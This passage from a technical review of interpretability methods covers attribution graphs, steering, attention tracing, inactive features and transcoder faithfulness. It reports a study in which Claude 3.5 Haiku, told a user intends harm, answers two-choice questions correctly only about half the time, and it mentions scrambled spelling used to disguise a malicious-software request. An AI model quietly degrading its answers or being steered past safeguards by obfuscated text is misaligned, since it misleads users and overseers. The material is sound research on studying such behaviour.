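Reversing the sign of a feature's activation puts the model in a state it does not normally reach, because activations are never negative. If effects were proportional, reversing a feature would have twice the effect of removing it. When features are redundant, however, reversing one can change the output even if removing it does not. In the circuit $\min(f_1+f_2, 1)$ with both features at 1, setting $f_1$ to 0 changes nothing, but setting it to −1 reduces the output to 0, which makes an unnecessary feature look necessary. Ameisen and colleagues used negative values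 because setting features to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

The experiment holds attention patterns fixed at those of the original run, so it supports two separate paths only under those patterns. In the ordinary model, suppressing the name might change where the heads attend, and so affect the "sport" path as well.

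If the range of layers covers all the features that should respond to a change, the forced MLP outputs overwrite their response, and the effect shrinks. Researchers therefore have to choose a range, but choosing the one with the largest effect on the output gives the result most favourable to the graph and makes the sizes of different effects hard to compare.

Ameisen and colleagues describe this kind of validation as "very coarse". A more demanding test is to predict a specific new answer, as when Hanna and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features and got "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues came closer to such a test with the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model output 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should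 then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The graph correctly separated the path for the last digit from the path for the size of the number, but it did not reliably predict the new digit.

Predicting effects from descriptions of features is harder still. Shi and colleagues summarize an experiment from May 2026 in which a language model was given three to five similar features and had to pick the one that would steer a prompt. A score of 0 meant a perfect ranking and 0.5 meant chance. The model scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activated each feature, and 0.446 when it also saw the promoted tokens. When it saw the activating texts and the later features that each candidate connects to, it scored 0.381, and with all the information together it scored 0.355. Connections thus help to distinguish features that look alike on a dashboard, but the predictions were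 still poor in this small test of ten groups.

### Dormant pathways

A patch can change the output through a route the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, raises this objection to patching a single direction within an activation while leaving the rest unchanged.

A very small network shows how this happens. It takes a number $x$, stores it as three hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The output is therefore always $x$ and comes entirely from $h_3$. It doesn't depend on $h_1$. It could be affected by $h_2$, but $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input.

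Let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input −1, so that the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0, -1)$. We then patch only the direction that points equally along $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two runs differ along this direction because $h_1$ differs. Moving the corrupted run to the clean value adds $(1, 1, 0)$, which gives $(0, 1, -1)$. The output is $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, the same as in the clean run. The patch restores the output by turning a difference in $h_1$, which the output ignores, into activity in $h_2$, which is zero in both unpatched runs. By the usual standard, the direction passes the denoising test perfectly, although it plays no part in how the network computes its output.

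Patching both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full gives $(1, 0, -1)$ and leaves the output at −1, which exposes the error. A direction's effect is suspect if patching the larger part that contains it has no effect. Makelov and colleagues also demonstrate this problem for subspaces larger than a single direction, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John".

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the case for treating every such direction as false, but the arithmetic of the small network still shows that restoring the right answer does not prove that the model normally uses the patched direction.

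Learned features are probably less exposed to this problem than directions that researchers find by searching for a large effect on the output. Features are trained to reconstruct the model's activity, and a dormant component doesn't help with that. But steering brings back some of the risk, because setting a feature to a negative or unusually high value can push the model into states where dormant pathways become active.

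### Self-repair

Removing a component can also lead researchers to underestimate its role, because later components may make up for the loss. In the task with Mary and John, some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When researchers remove one of these heads, backup heads that normally contribute little take over part of its role. The copy suppression head also offsets part of the loss, because it has less to suppress once the prediction weakens.

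Heimersheim and Nanda reply that such repair is usually incomplete. They cite a 2023 study in which later components restored about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. If a head adds 2 to a logit and later components restore 1.4, removing the head still lowers the logit by 0.6, which is large enough to notice. But a researcher who applies a strict threshold to several similar heads could easily discard all of them.

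The head contributed 2 on the original run, but removing it has a net effect of only 0.6 when later components can respond. A researcher can measure the contribution by removing the head while holding all later components at their original values. Finding the backups requires removing the head and its suspected substitutes together, just as the redundancy in $\min(f_1+f_2, 1)$ appears only when both features are set to zero.

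Attribution patching can miss repair entirely. If a backup feature is well below its threshold on the clean run, its gradient is zero, so the estimate leaves out how it would respond to the original feature's removal. Steering with frozen attention can also miss repair. The copy suppression head normally attends less to the earlier word when the prediction weakens, but it cannot do so if attention patterns are frozen. The steering experiment may then overstate how much the freely running model depends on the feature.

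## What feature graphs leave out: attention, inactive features and reconstruction error

Researchers can use steering to test a path only after they have found it, and some steps never appear in an attribution graph. The graph contains the features active on a prompt and the information that passes between them. If the decisive step is something else, the graph can fail to explain the output even when every edge is correct.

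### Copying without a reason

One prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions visits to an "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph of this prompt, features for "Sally" at the earlier mention of the name have direct edges to features that promote "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. Attention heads therefore copied the name forward, but the graph does not show why they copied this word rather than another.

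The model probably predicts "Sally" by induction, since "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time and the text has just reached "Aunt" again. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in two-layer models in 2021 by studying where the attention heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backward on this prompt.

Suppose a head at the final position has an attention weight of 0.8 on "Sally" and 0.02 on "sad". A feature at each word has an activation of 2, and at full attention each unit of activation would add 1.5 to the target feature's input. The edge weights are then 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 and 2 × 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.06. They differ only because of the attention weights. The method treats attention weights as constants, which have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain why the weight on "Sally" is 0.8.

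The missing step is harder to guess for multiple-choice questions than for induction. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the model's answer, "B", to the token "B" in the question, to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", and to features that promote "B". It doesn't show how the model selected 1945. Through further manual work, the researchers found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these were crucial. But they could only guess how the features led the model to the letter.

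Freezing attention can also change the result of a steering experiment. In a companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, Haiku began to comply with a disguised harmful request, then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. The graph linked "However" to features for the start of a new sentence. When the researchers set these features to zero with attention frozen, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond, the same change made the model continue to comply. The features seem to contribute to the refusal mainly by affecting attention.

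Later work also holds attention constant because this makes tracing manageable. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in an image generator this way and leaves the causes of attention patterns to future research.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$ is

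$$s_{q,k} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. An SAE can write each of the two vectors as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the sums gives

$$s_{q,k} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,a_j\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

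where $i$ runs over the features at the query position and $j$ over those at the key position. Each term belongs to a pair of features. If a query-side feature has an activation of 2, a key-side feature has an activation of 3, and the matrix gives their directions an interaction of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A pair with a negative interaction lowers the score. This decomposition is called QK attribution.

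If 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 such feature pairs for every two positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

The decomposition explains the score but not directly the attention weight, because each position's weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose one position has a score of 3 and nine others have a score of 0. The softmax gives the first position 69% of the attention. If the score of one of the others rises to 3, the first position's share falls to 42%, although its own score and all the pairs behind it have not changed. An explanation of why a head attended to one word may therefore depend on what kept the scores of other words low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores too, but they have to search them for important negative effects by hand.

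Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. In a graph built with a CLT, an edge may combine many routes through several layers. In a model with 16 heads per layer, a vector can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, so it has 17 options at every layer. Across five layers, that makes about 1.4 million routes, without counting the token positions they could pass through.

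Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in a row. The share of an edge that head $h$ carries, its head loading, is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\,A^h_{t,s}$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features and $A^h_{t,s}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The price is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, so they may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt in question. The researchers also tried two designs that keep the transcoders, but reconstruction errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

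### What the pairs show

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the output. Their scores come from two kinds of interaction: one favours any name, and the other favours names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected 3–10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of those heads only. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

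These features can be active at "Sally" only if information about "Aunt" has already moved there. Attention heads move it by attending from "Sally" back to "Aunt". In these heads, query-side features for first names interact with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

This mechanism is less general than the usual description of induction, which applies to any repeated token. But when the researchers changed the name to "Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", they found both kinds of matching. Features for "Mary" interacted with features for a token that follows "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. Other interactions also contributed, and the analysis leaves out the effect of position, which should matter if a text mentions several aunts.

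The steering experiment also shows signs of self-repair. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that, without the freezing, heads in later layers start to attend to "Sally" when the original heads stop.

On the World War II question, the heads that carry the answer respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the attention score comes from the constant term on the query side, so these heads favour correct answers in any context. The preference is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on answer B and injected them into answer A or C, and report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism.

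They had also expected Haiku to check a statement by working out the answer and comparing, for example by recalling the colour of bananas and matching it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. With either "yellow" or "red" in the question, the graph has strong edges from features on "banana" to the features behind the answer, and the input features do not differ in any way that would explain why one answer is "Yes" and the other "No". The difference is in which attention heads carry the edges, since one set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does when it doesn't.

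Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In this case, the original method's list of features and edges would miss the distinction on which the answer depends.

Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", Haiku answers "grand" ("large"). Kamath and colleagues traced the edges from "small" to "large" features to a limited group of attention heads. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict "petit" ("small") and its synonyms. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) supports the general approach, though not every detail. It studied a similar prompt asking for the opposite of "large", in a model trained further to make its attention sparse. Five pairs of keys and queries carried 80% of the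 connection. In that model, however, the "opposite" features mainly affected the keys, while features for the bracketed tokens affected the queries.

All these results come from a few prompts. Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on the prompt they are studying, but they do not expect that to be its only role on other text. QK attribution does not require SAEs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features in the space of queries and keys without training a second network.

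### Stated harmful intent and wrong answers

The largest test of this kind of explanation covers 129 questions. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku questions with two possible answers, first alone and then after a statement that the user planned to do harm with the answer. They reported these accuracies:

| Condition | Accuracy |
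|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| With harmful intent | 48.1% |
| With harmful intent, one refusal feature suppressed | 93% |
| With harmful intent, a harm feature strengthened on the wrong answer | 81% |
| With harmful intent, base model before post-training | 100% |

With two answers to choose from, 48.1% is about what guessing would produce. A model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero.

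The stated intent usually did not change which answer the model represented as correct, because the "correct answer" features were still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. The result also can't be explained by a later layer reversing a correct choice made by the heads, because the heads themselves often attended more to the wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues therefore looked for features that interfere with these heads. They found one that is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing this "refuse and redirect" feature produced the 93% in the table. Suppressing it only on the query side of some heads in the middle layers had the same effect. The second experiment is stronger evidence, because suppressing a refusal feature everywhere could restore accuracy in many ways unrelated to attention.

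The refusal feature interacts with key-side features for harmful content, and this interaction is 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. This lowers the score wherever the model detects harm, which can push the right answer below the wrong one. The refusal feature's interaction with the "correct answer" features is negligible.

Suppressing the harm feature on the right answer did not consistently restore accuracy, as it should have if this were the whole mechanism. Strengthening the feature on the wrong answer worked better, but required changes in more layers. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its detection of harm over many features and layers. They also found that the refusal feature interacts with the SAE's errors in ways they could not explain. The study is an informal research note on one model, but it establishes that a feature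 can change an answer by redirecting attention, an effect that an attribution graph with frozen attention would miss.

### Replacing attention with sparse units

QK attribution treats each of a model's attention heads as a separate unit. If several heads share one operation, or one head performs several, the feature pairs behind a single head's score may be misleading. Both cases are forms of attention superposition, the counterpart of superposition in neurons.

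In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report evidence from an 18-layer model that an attention feature can be spread across several heads. They trained multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and many features became harder to interpret. But multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. An earlier attempt to train a complete replacement for an attention layer produced some interpretable heads, but training was difficult and the results were messy.

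He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a replacement they call Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). It imitates the output of an attention layer with thousands of small units, of which only a few are active on each token. At position $t$, unit $i$ computes

$$z_t^i = \sum_{s\le t} A_{t,s}\,\big(w_v^i \cdot x_s\big)$$

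and adds $z_t^i$ times a fixed vector $w_o^i$ to the stream. A unit therefore reads one direction and writes one direction, like a transcoder feature that can also read from earlier tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 units and kept the 128 with the largest values at each token.

On the prompt "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units do the same for 62.

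He et al. found that about a quarter of the Lorsa units they learned were spread over several of the original heads. In automated tests on a smaller model, Lorsa units were about as interpretable as SAE features: they scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. However, the part of a unit that determines where it attends remains complicated. He et al. could not simplify it to one direction without a large loss of accuracy, and groups of units share the same attention pattern, so QK attribution is still needed.

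In February 2026, the same group, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models, according to the release notes of its software library *Llamascopium*. The team released the components for Qwen3-1.7B as Llama Scope 2. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could build graphs from these components. The graphs show attention units as separate nodes and list the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each unit's attention.

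This makes the missing step visible to anyone who selects a node, at least in a small model. But a Lorsa also adds reconstruction errors, because it approximates attention. A CLT graph uses the original attention layers, so its only reconstruction errors come from the MLPs.

### Inactive features

An attribution graph includes only active features, but an inactive feature may be the reason for an answer if the model would have answered differently had that feature been active.

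The companion study to *Circuit Tracing* found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, it apologized. The apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations between a user and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known people and known answers suppress them.

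On the Jordan prompt, this suppression lets the model answer. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1, gets +3 from the conversation format, and gets −4 from the features for a known name. Its total input is −1, which is below the threshold, so it is inactive. A standard graph has no node for it and omits both the +3 and the −4. The graph would show how the model got from the name to basketball, but not why it answered instead of saying it couldn't.

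Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph and trace its inputs as usual, but they first have to know which feature to add. In this case, they compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and examined every feature that was active on at least one prompt in the pair. The "can't answer" features are active on the Batkin prompt, so they may have been suppressed on the Jordan prompt.

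Steering mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed these features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. The experiments also required changes much larger than the features' normal activations. The features the researchers found are probably only part of the mechanism.

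The same circuit may explain some false answers. Haiku attributed a well-known paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was not one of its authors. The "known answer" features were weakly active on this prompt, and substantially suppressing them led the model to refuse. The model apparently recognized Karpathy's name and so suppressed the refusal, although it could not produce a correct title.

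Like activation patching, contrasting pairs reveal only what differs between the two prompts, so they miss any feature the model suppresses on both. The researcher also has to suspect in advance what the model might have done instead.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching instead for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active, which would not require a second prompt. The feature in the example qualifies, since removing the −4 source raises its input to 3. But if two sources each contributed −4, the input would be −5, and removing either one would raise it only to −1. A search that removes one source at a time would then miss the feature, just as patching redundant features one at a time finds neither.

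### Error nodes

An error node might contain a single missing concept, many small inaccuracies, or a computation the dictionary has no features for. A researcher can see how much the node contributed, but not which of these it contains.

On ordinary prompts, a graph may still show a clear path despite its error nodes, but Ameisen and colleagues give an example where it does not. They disguised the key words in a request for malicious software by scrambling their spelling, and Haiku refused the request. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognized the request.

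The researchers do not find this surprising, because such text was rare in the CLT's training data. The CLT's features are likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs. This is a particular drawback for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which often involve unusual text.

Error nodes also limit the newer methods. On the World War II question, QK attribution showed how the "correct answer" features direct attention to 1945, but not how these features became active. The graph suggests that the features combine information about the year with information about the end of the war from the question. Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how this information moved between tokens, but error nodes hid the inputs.

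Some mistakes don't appear as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues point out that labels are usually too coarse to describe exactly when a feature is active. A reader who relies on a feature's label can therefore misinterpret the feature, even if it reconstructs its share of the activity perfectly.

### Which conclusions survive

When attention is frozen, a graph still shows which information reached the output, given where the heads attended. On the Michael Jordan prompt, a reader can trace the path from the name through the basketball features to the answer without knowing why the heads attended to the name. But a weak edge, such as the one from "National" in the acronym graph, is not evidence that the token was unimportant. The graph also cannot be used to predict what happens when a change in wording makes the heads attend elsewhere.

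Leaving out inactive features does not affect the edges between active ones, but unless researchers search separately for suppressed features, they cannot explain why the model did not give a different answer. A graph of the Jordan prompt can support a claim about how the model arrived at "basketball", but not a claim that the name had no other role.

Contributions from known features remain valid when the graph contains error nodes. If a refusal feature has an input of 5, of which 4 comes from error nodes, the remaining 1 still comes from features the graph identifies. But the researcher can't conclude that these features were the main cause, or that a concept played no part just because no feature for it appears. For the scrambled request, the graph can show that refusal features contributed to the reply, but not whether the model decoded the words or reacted to the strange spelling.

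## Whether the replacement model computes as the original does

An attribution graph can omit steps of a computation, but there is also a more basic doubt about the steps it does contain. They are steps of the replacement model, whereas researchers want to know about the original. The inference from one to the other usually runs like this:

1. The graph describes how the replacement model produces its output on a prompt.
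2. On that prompt, the replacement model's activations match the original's.
3. Therefore the graph describes how the original produces its output.

The attribution edges describe the replacement model's computation because they are calculated from that model's own arithmetic. The replacement model reproduces the original's values exactly if the researcher adds the error terms, and approximately otherwise. But this doesn't show that the edges describe the original's computation, because two systems can reach the same values by different steps. That would follow only if the two models also took the same steps.

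Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model computes as the original does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list and you can't tell from the list which one was used. Mechanistic faithfulness differs from circuit faithfulness, the score for sparse feature circuits.

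Olah traces the problem to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, so any set of readable features that rebuilds the activation is a valid description. A transcoder also implies something about how the MLP gets from its input to its output, and this can be wrong even if every feature is readable and the error is small.

There is some reason to expect the missing premise to be roughly true, because a transcoder has to reproduce the output of a real MLP layer after a single nonlinear step, which leaves limited room for a different method. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory contents had to match after every operation would probably be the same program. This argument's strength depends on how closely the two models agree and on whether each feature covers only one step.

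### How closely the two models match

Without error terms, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original model's most likely token on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took these prompts from a public text collection, keeping only short passages where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. This removes easy tokens, so the figure is probably lower than it would be on unselected text. Barez and colleagues still cite the 50% figure in their November 2026 survey.

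The CLT's reconstruction error was about 11.5% of the size of the MLP outputs for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

The replacement model can agree with the original much more often on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) replaced the MLPs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with transcoders and found the same top token in 98.7% of cases on its own task prompts. It concludes that the quality of the transcoders cannot explain why one kind of circuit was missing from that model. This assumes that a replacement with the same outputs also computes them in the same way. The high agreement makes it unlikely that the transcoders lost information the task needs, but they could still have processed that information in different steps. If so, the circuit might be missing only from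 the replacement model.

The usual measures of a good match, reconstruction error and agreement with the original model's predictions, do not always improve together. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained transcoders with and without an extra loss term that helps their outputs fit into the rest of the model. Without the term, reconstruction error stayed very low, but replacing the model's layers with the transcoders changed its predictions more.

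A review of work by several laboratories, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, includes a similar result for GPT-2. Further training on GPT-2's predictions reduced the KL divergence, which measures how far the replacement model's output distribution is from GPT-2's, from 0.33 to 0.20. The reconstruction error barely changed, and the replacement score of the graphs fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The replacement model therefore imitated GPT-2's output better, but its graphs traced slightly less of that output back to the input.

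### Responses to a disturbance

If two models take the same steps, disturbing one of those steps should have the same effect in both. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in two ways besides steering individual supernodes.

On 20 prompts, researchers switched off each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how much the activity of each later feature changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures put all pairs of features in the same order. A strong connection in a graph therefore usually indicates a strong effect in the original model. However, the test does not distinguish positive effects from negative ones. As with steering, frozen attention also makes some of the agreement on direct connections automatic.

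The other test compared the original with the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers perturbed the residual stream at one token in both models, for example by changing an earlier feature, and measured the resulting change at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

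A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Two vectors of equal length at that angle have a squared difference of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length, so the mismatch at this stage seems to be mostly in the direction of the change rather than its size. A breakdown by layer and kind of disturbance gives cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.8.

Further on, the direction of the change gets gradually less accurate, and its size can end up badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization is the cause. If a disturbance doubles the length of the stream, the original model divides everything it reads by twice as much, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number. Both models also had frozen attention patterns, so the test leaves out any differences caused by heads attending elsewhere.

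These results support short stretches of a graph better than long ones. Predictions are fairly reliable for features a layer or two later, but not for features at the far end of a long chain.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed the original model's activations more accurately but showed signs of being slightly less faithful under perturbation. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the replacement model's steps are more similar to the original's.

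### A feature that the original does not have

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can go wrong even with a single layer. The network computes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these two units for every entry. Olah then made one input, whose first three entries are 1 and the rest 0, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that is active on this input and writes all three ones at once, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The network has no such unit and processes the repeated input like any other.

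The replacement model's outputs match the network's on the repeated input but differ when the input changes. Suppose the additional feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which is 1 when all three entries are 1. If the first entry falls to 0.5, the network outputs (0.5, 1, 1). The feature's activation also falls to 0.5, so the feature alone writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph of the repeated input would show every output depending on all three entries, although in the network each output depends only on the corresponding entry.

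The layer's Jacobian, its table of derivatives, records exactly this difference. Olah therefore suggests adding a penalty to the training of transcoders:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. In the toy model, it removed the false feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

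*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.3, and almost all of that came from features that closely resemble single neurons. Part of this large mismatch may be harmless. If a model stores a feature across ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the MLP's Jacobian to contain many small side effects that a good transcoder should leave out. The cosine similarity alone therefore doesn't show how much of the mismatch is error.

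### Copenhagen and Denmark

A CLT can depart from the original model's computation more freely than per-layer transcoders can, because a CLT feature can supply the output of a much later layer directly instead of following the model one layer at a time. This weakens the argument that each feature has to match a single step.

This freedom is meant to merge the chains of near-copies that per-layer transcoders produce. A likely cause is that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so information from early layers becomes relatively weaker unless later layers keep amplifying it. If a per-layer dictionary lacks one of the copies, the trace breaks off there. If the copies only amplify, merging them into one feature loses little.

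Merging can lose interactions between features, as the graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" show. In the graph built with per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other through successive layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful on this prompt. But the per-layer graph also describes a replacement model, so it doesn't prove that the original works this way.

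### Two steps rewritten as one

To settle whether a CLT can skip a real step, researchers need a network whose steps they already know. Lange and colleagues (2026) built one by hand in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

The first layer has four neurons:

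$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and the first XOR is true. If also $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, then $g = 1$, and the second layer gives $i = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If only one XOR is true, the intermediate values sum to 1, so $i = 1 - 1 = 0$. The second layer uses only the four intermediate values, not the original inputs.

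Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features alone produced both the intermediate values and the final answer. Per-layer transcoders on the same network preserved the two-step computation, and their second-layer features read only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

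One step is enough because a feature can recognize a whole combination of inputs. The feature

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

is 1 for the combination in the example and 0 for the other 15. It can write 1 to $e$, $g$ and $i$ simultaneously. A table of such features, one for each combination that matters, gives every correct value without computing an XOR. The trained CLT found a more compact version of this. Four of its features respond to the four combinations that make the whole expression true, and the other four cancel intermediate values when one of the XORs is false.

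### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

A faithful copy of this network would have three active features on each of the 4 inputs that make the expression true, one on each of the 8 that make a single XOR true, and none on the remaining 4. It would average 1.25 active features per input, while a lookup table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs in the first two groups would average 0.75. Training penalizes active features, so with enough features available, the table incurs a smaller penalty.

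The form of the penalty adds to this advantage. For each feature, the CLT penalty concatenates the decoder vectors for all layers and uses the length of the result. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers therefore has a total length of $\sqrt{N}$. With four layers the length is 2, whereas four separate features have a combined length of 4. The tanh function widens the gap. If the activation and the constant $c$ are both 1, the penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96, for the single feature and 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05, for the four separate features. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty.

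The reconstruction term does not correct this, because it rewards matching the original model's outputs and both solutions match them. No part of the training favours the solution that computes them in the same steps as the original model.

The example is so small that it may exaggerate the danger. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional binary input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. Lange and colleagues accept that a lookup table may be impossible for many of the things a language model does, which would force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps. Their result shows that a CLT can match the original model perfectly and still give the wrong circuit, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

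Some readers of the work questioned whether the difference matters if the outputs are always the same. One considered unfaithfulness a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1, where an unfaithful replacement should give different answers. The simple lookup table fails this test. For $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network has $e = 2$ and so $i = 1$. In the table, the features that write to $i$ all stay at zero, so it gives $i = 0$.

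The researchers welcomed the test but held that faithfulness requires more. One program might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, yet both would give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Such differences matter in practice to people who use attribution graphs, because they also want to predict what happens when they change an intermediate value, and the two programs would respond differently to that change.

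### GPT-2, Gemma 2 and a software licence

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, their early features should do a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matching conditions, including training all layers together. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

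They then drew graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B and summed the positive contributions to the most likely token, layer by layer. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution accumulated steadily through the model.

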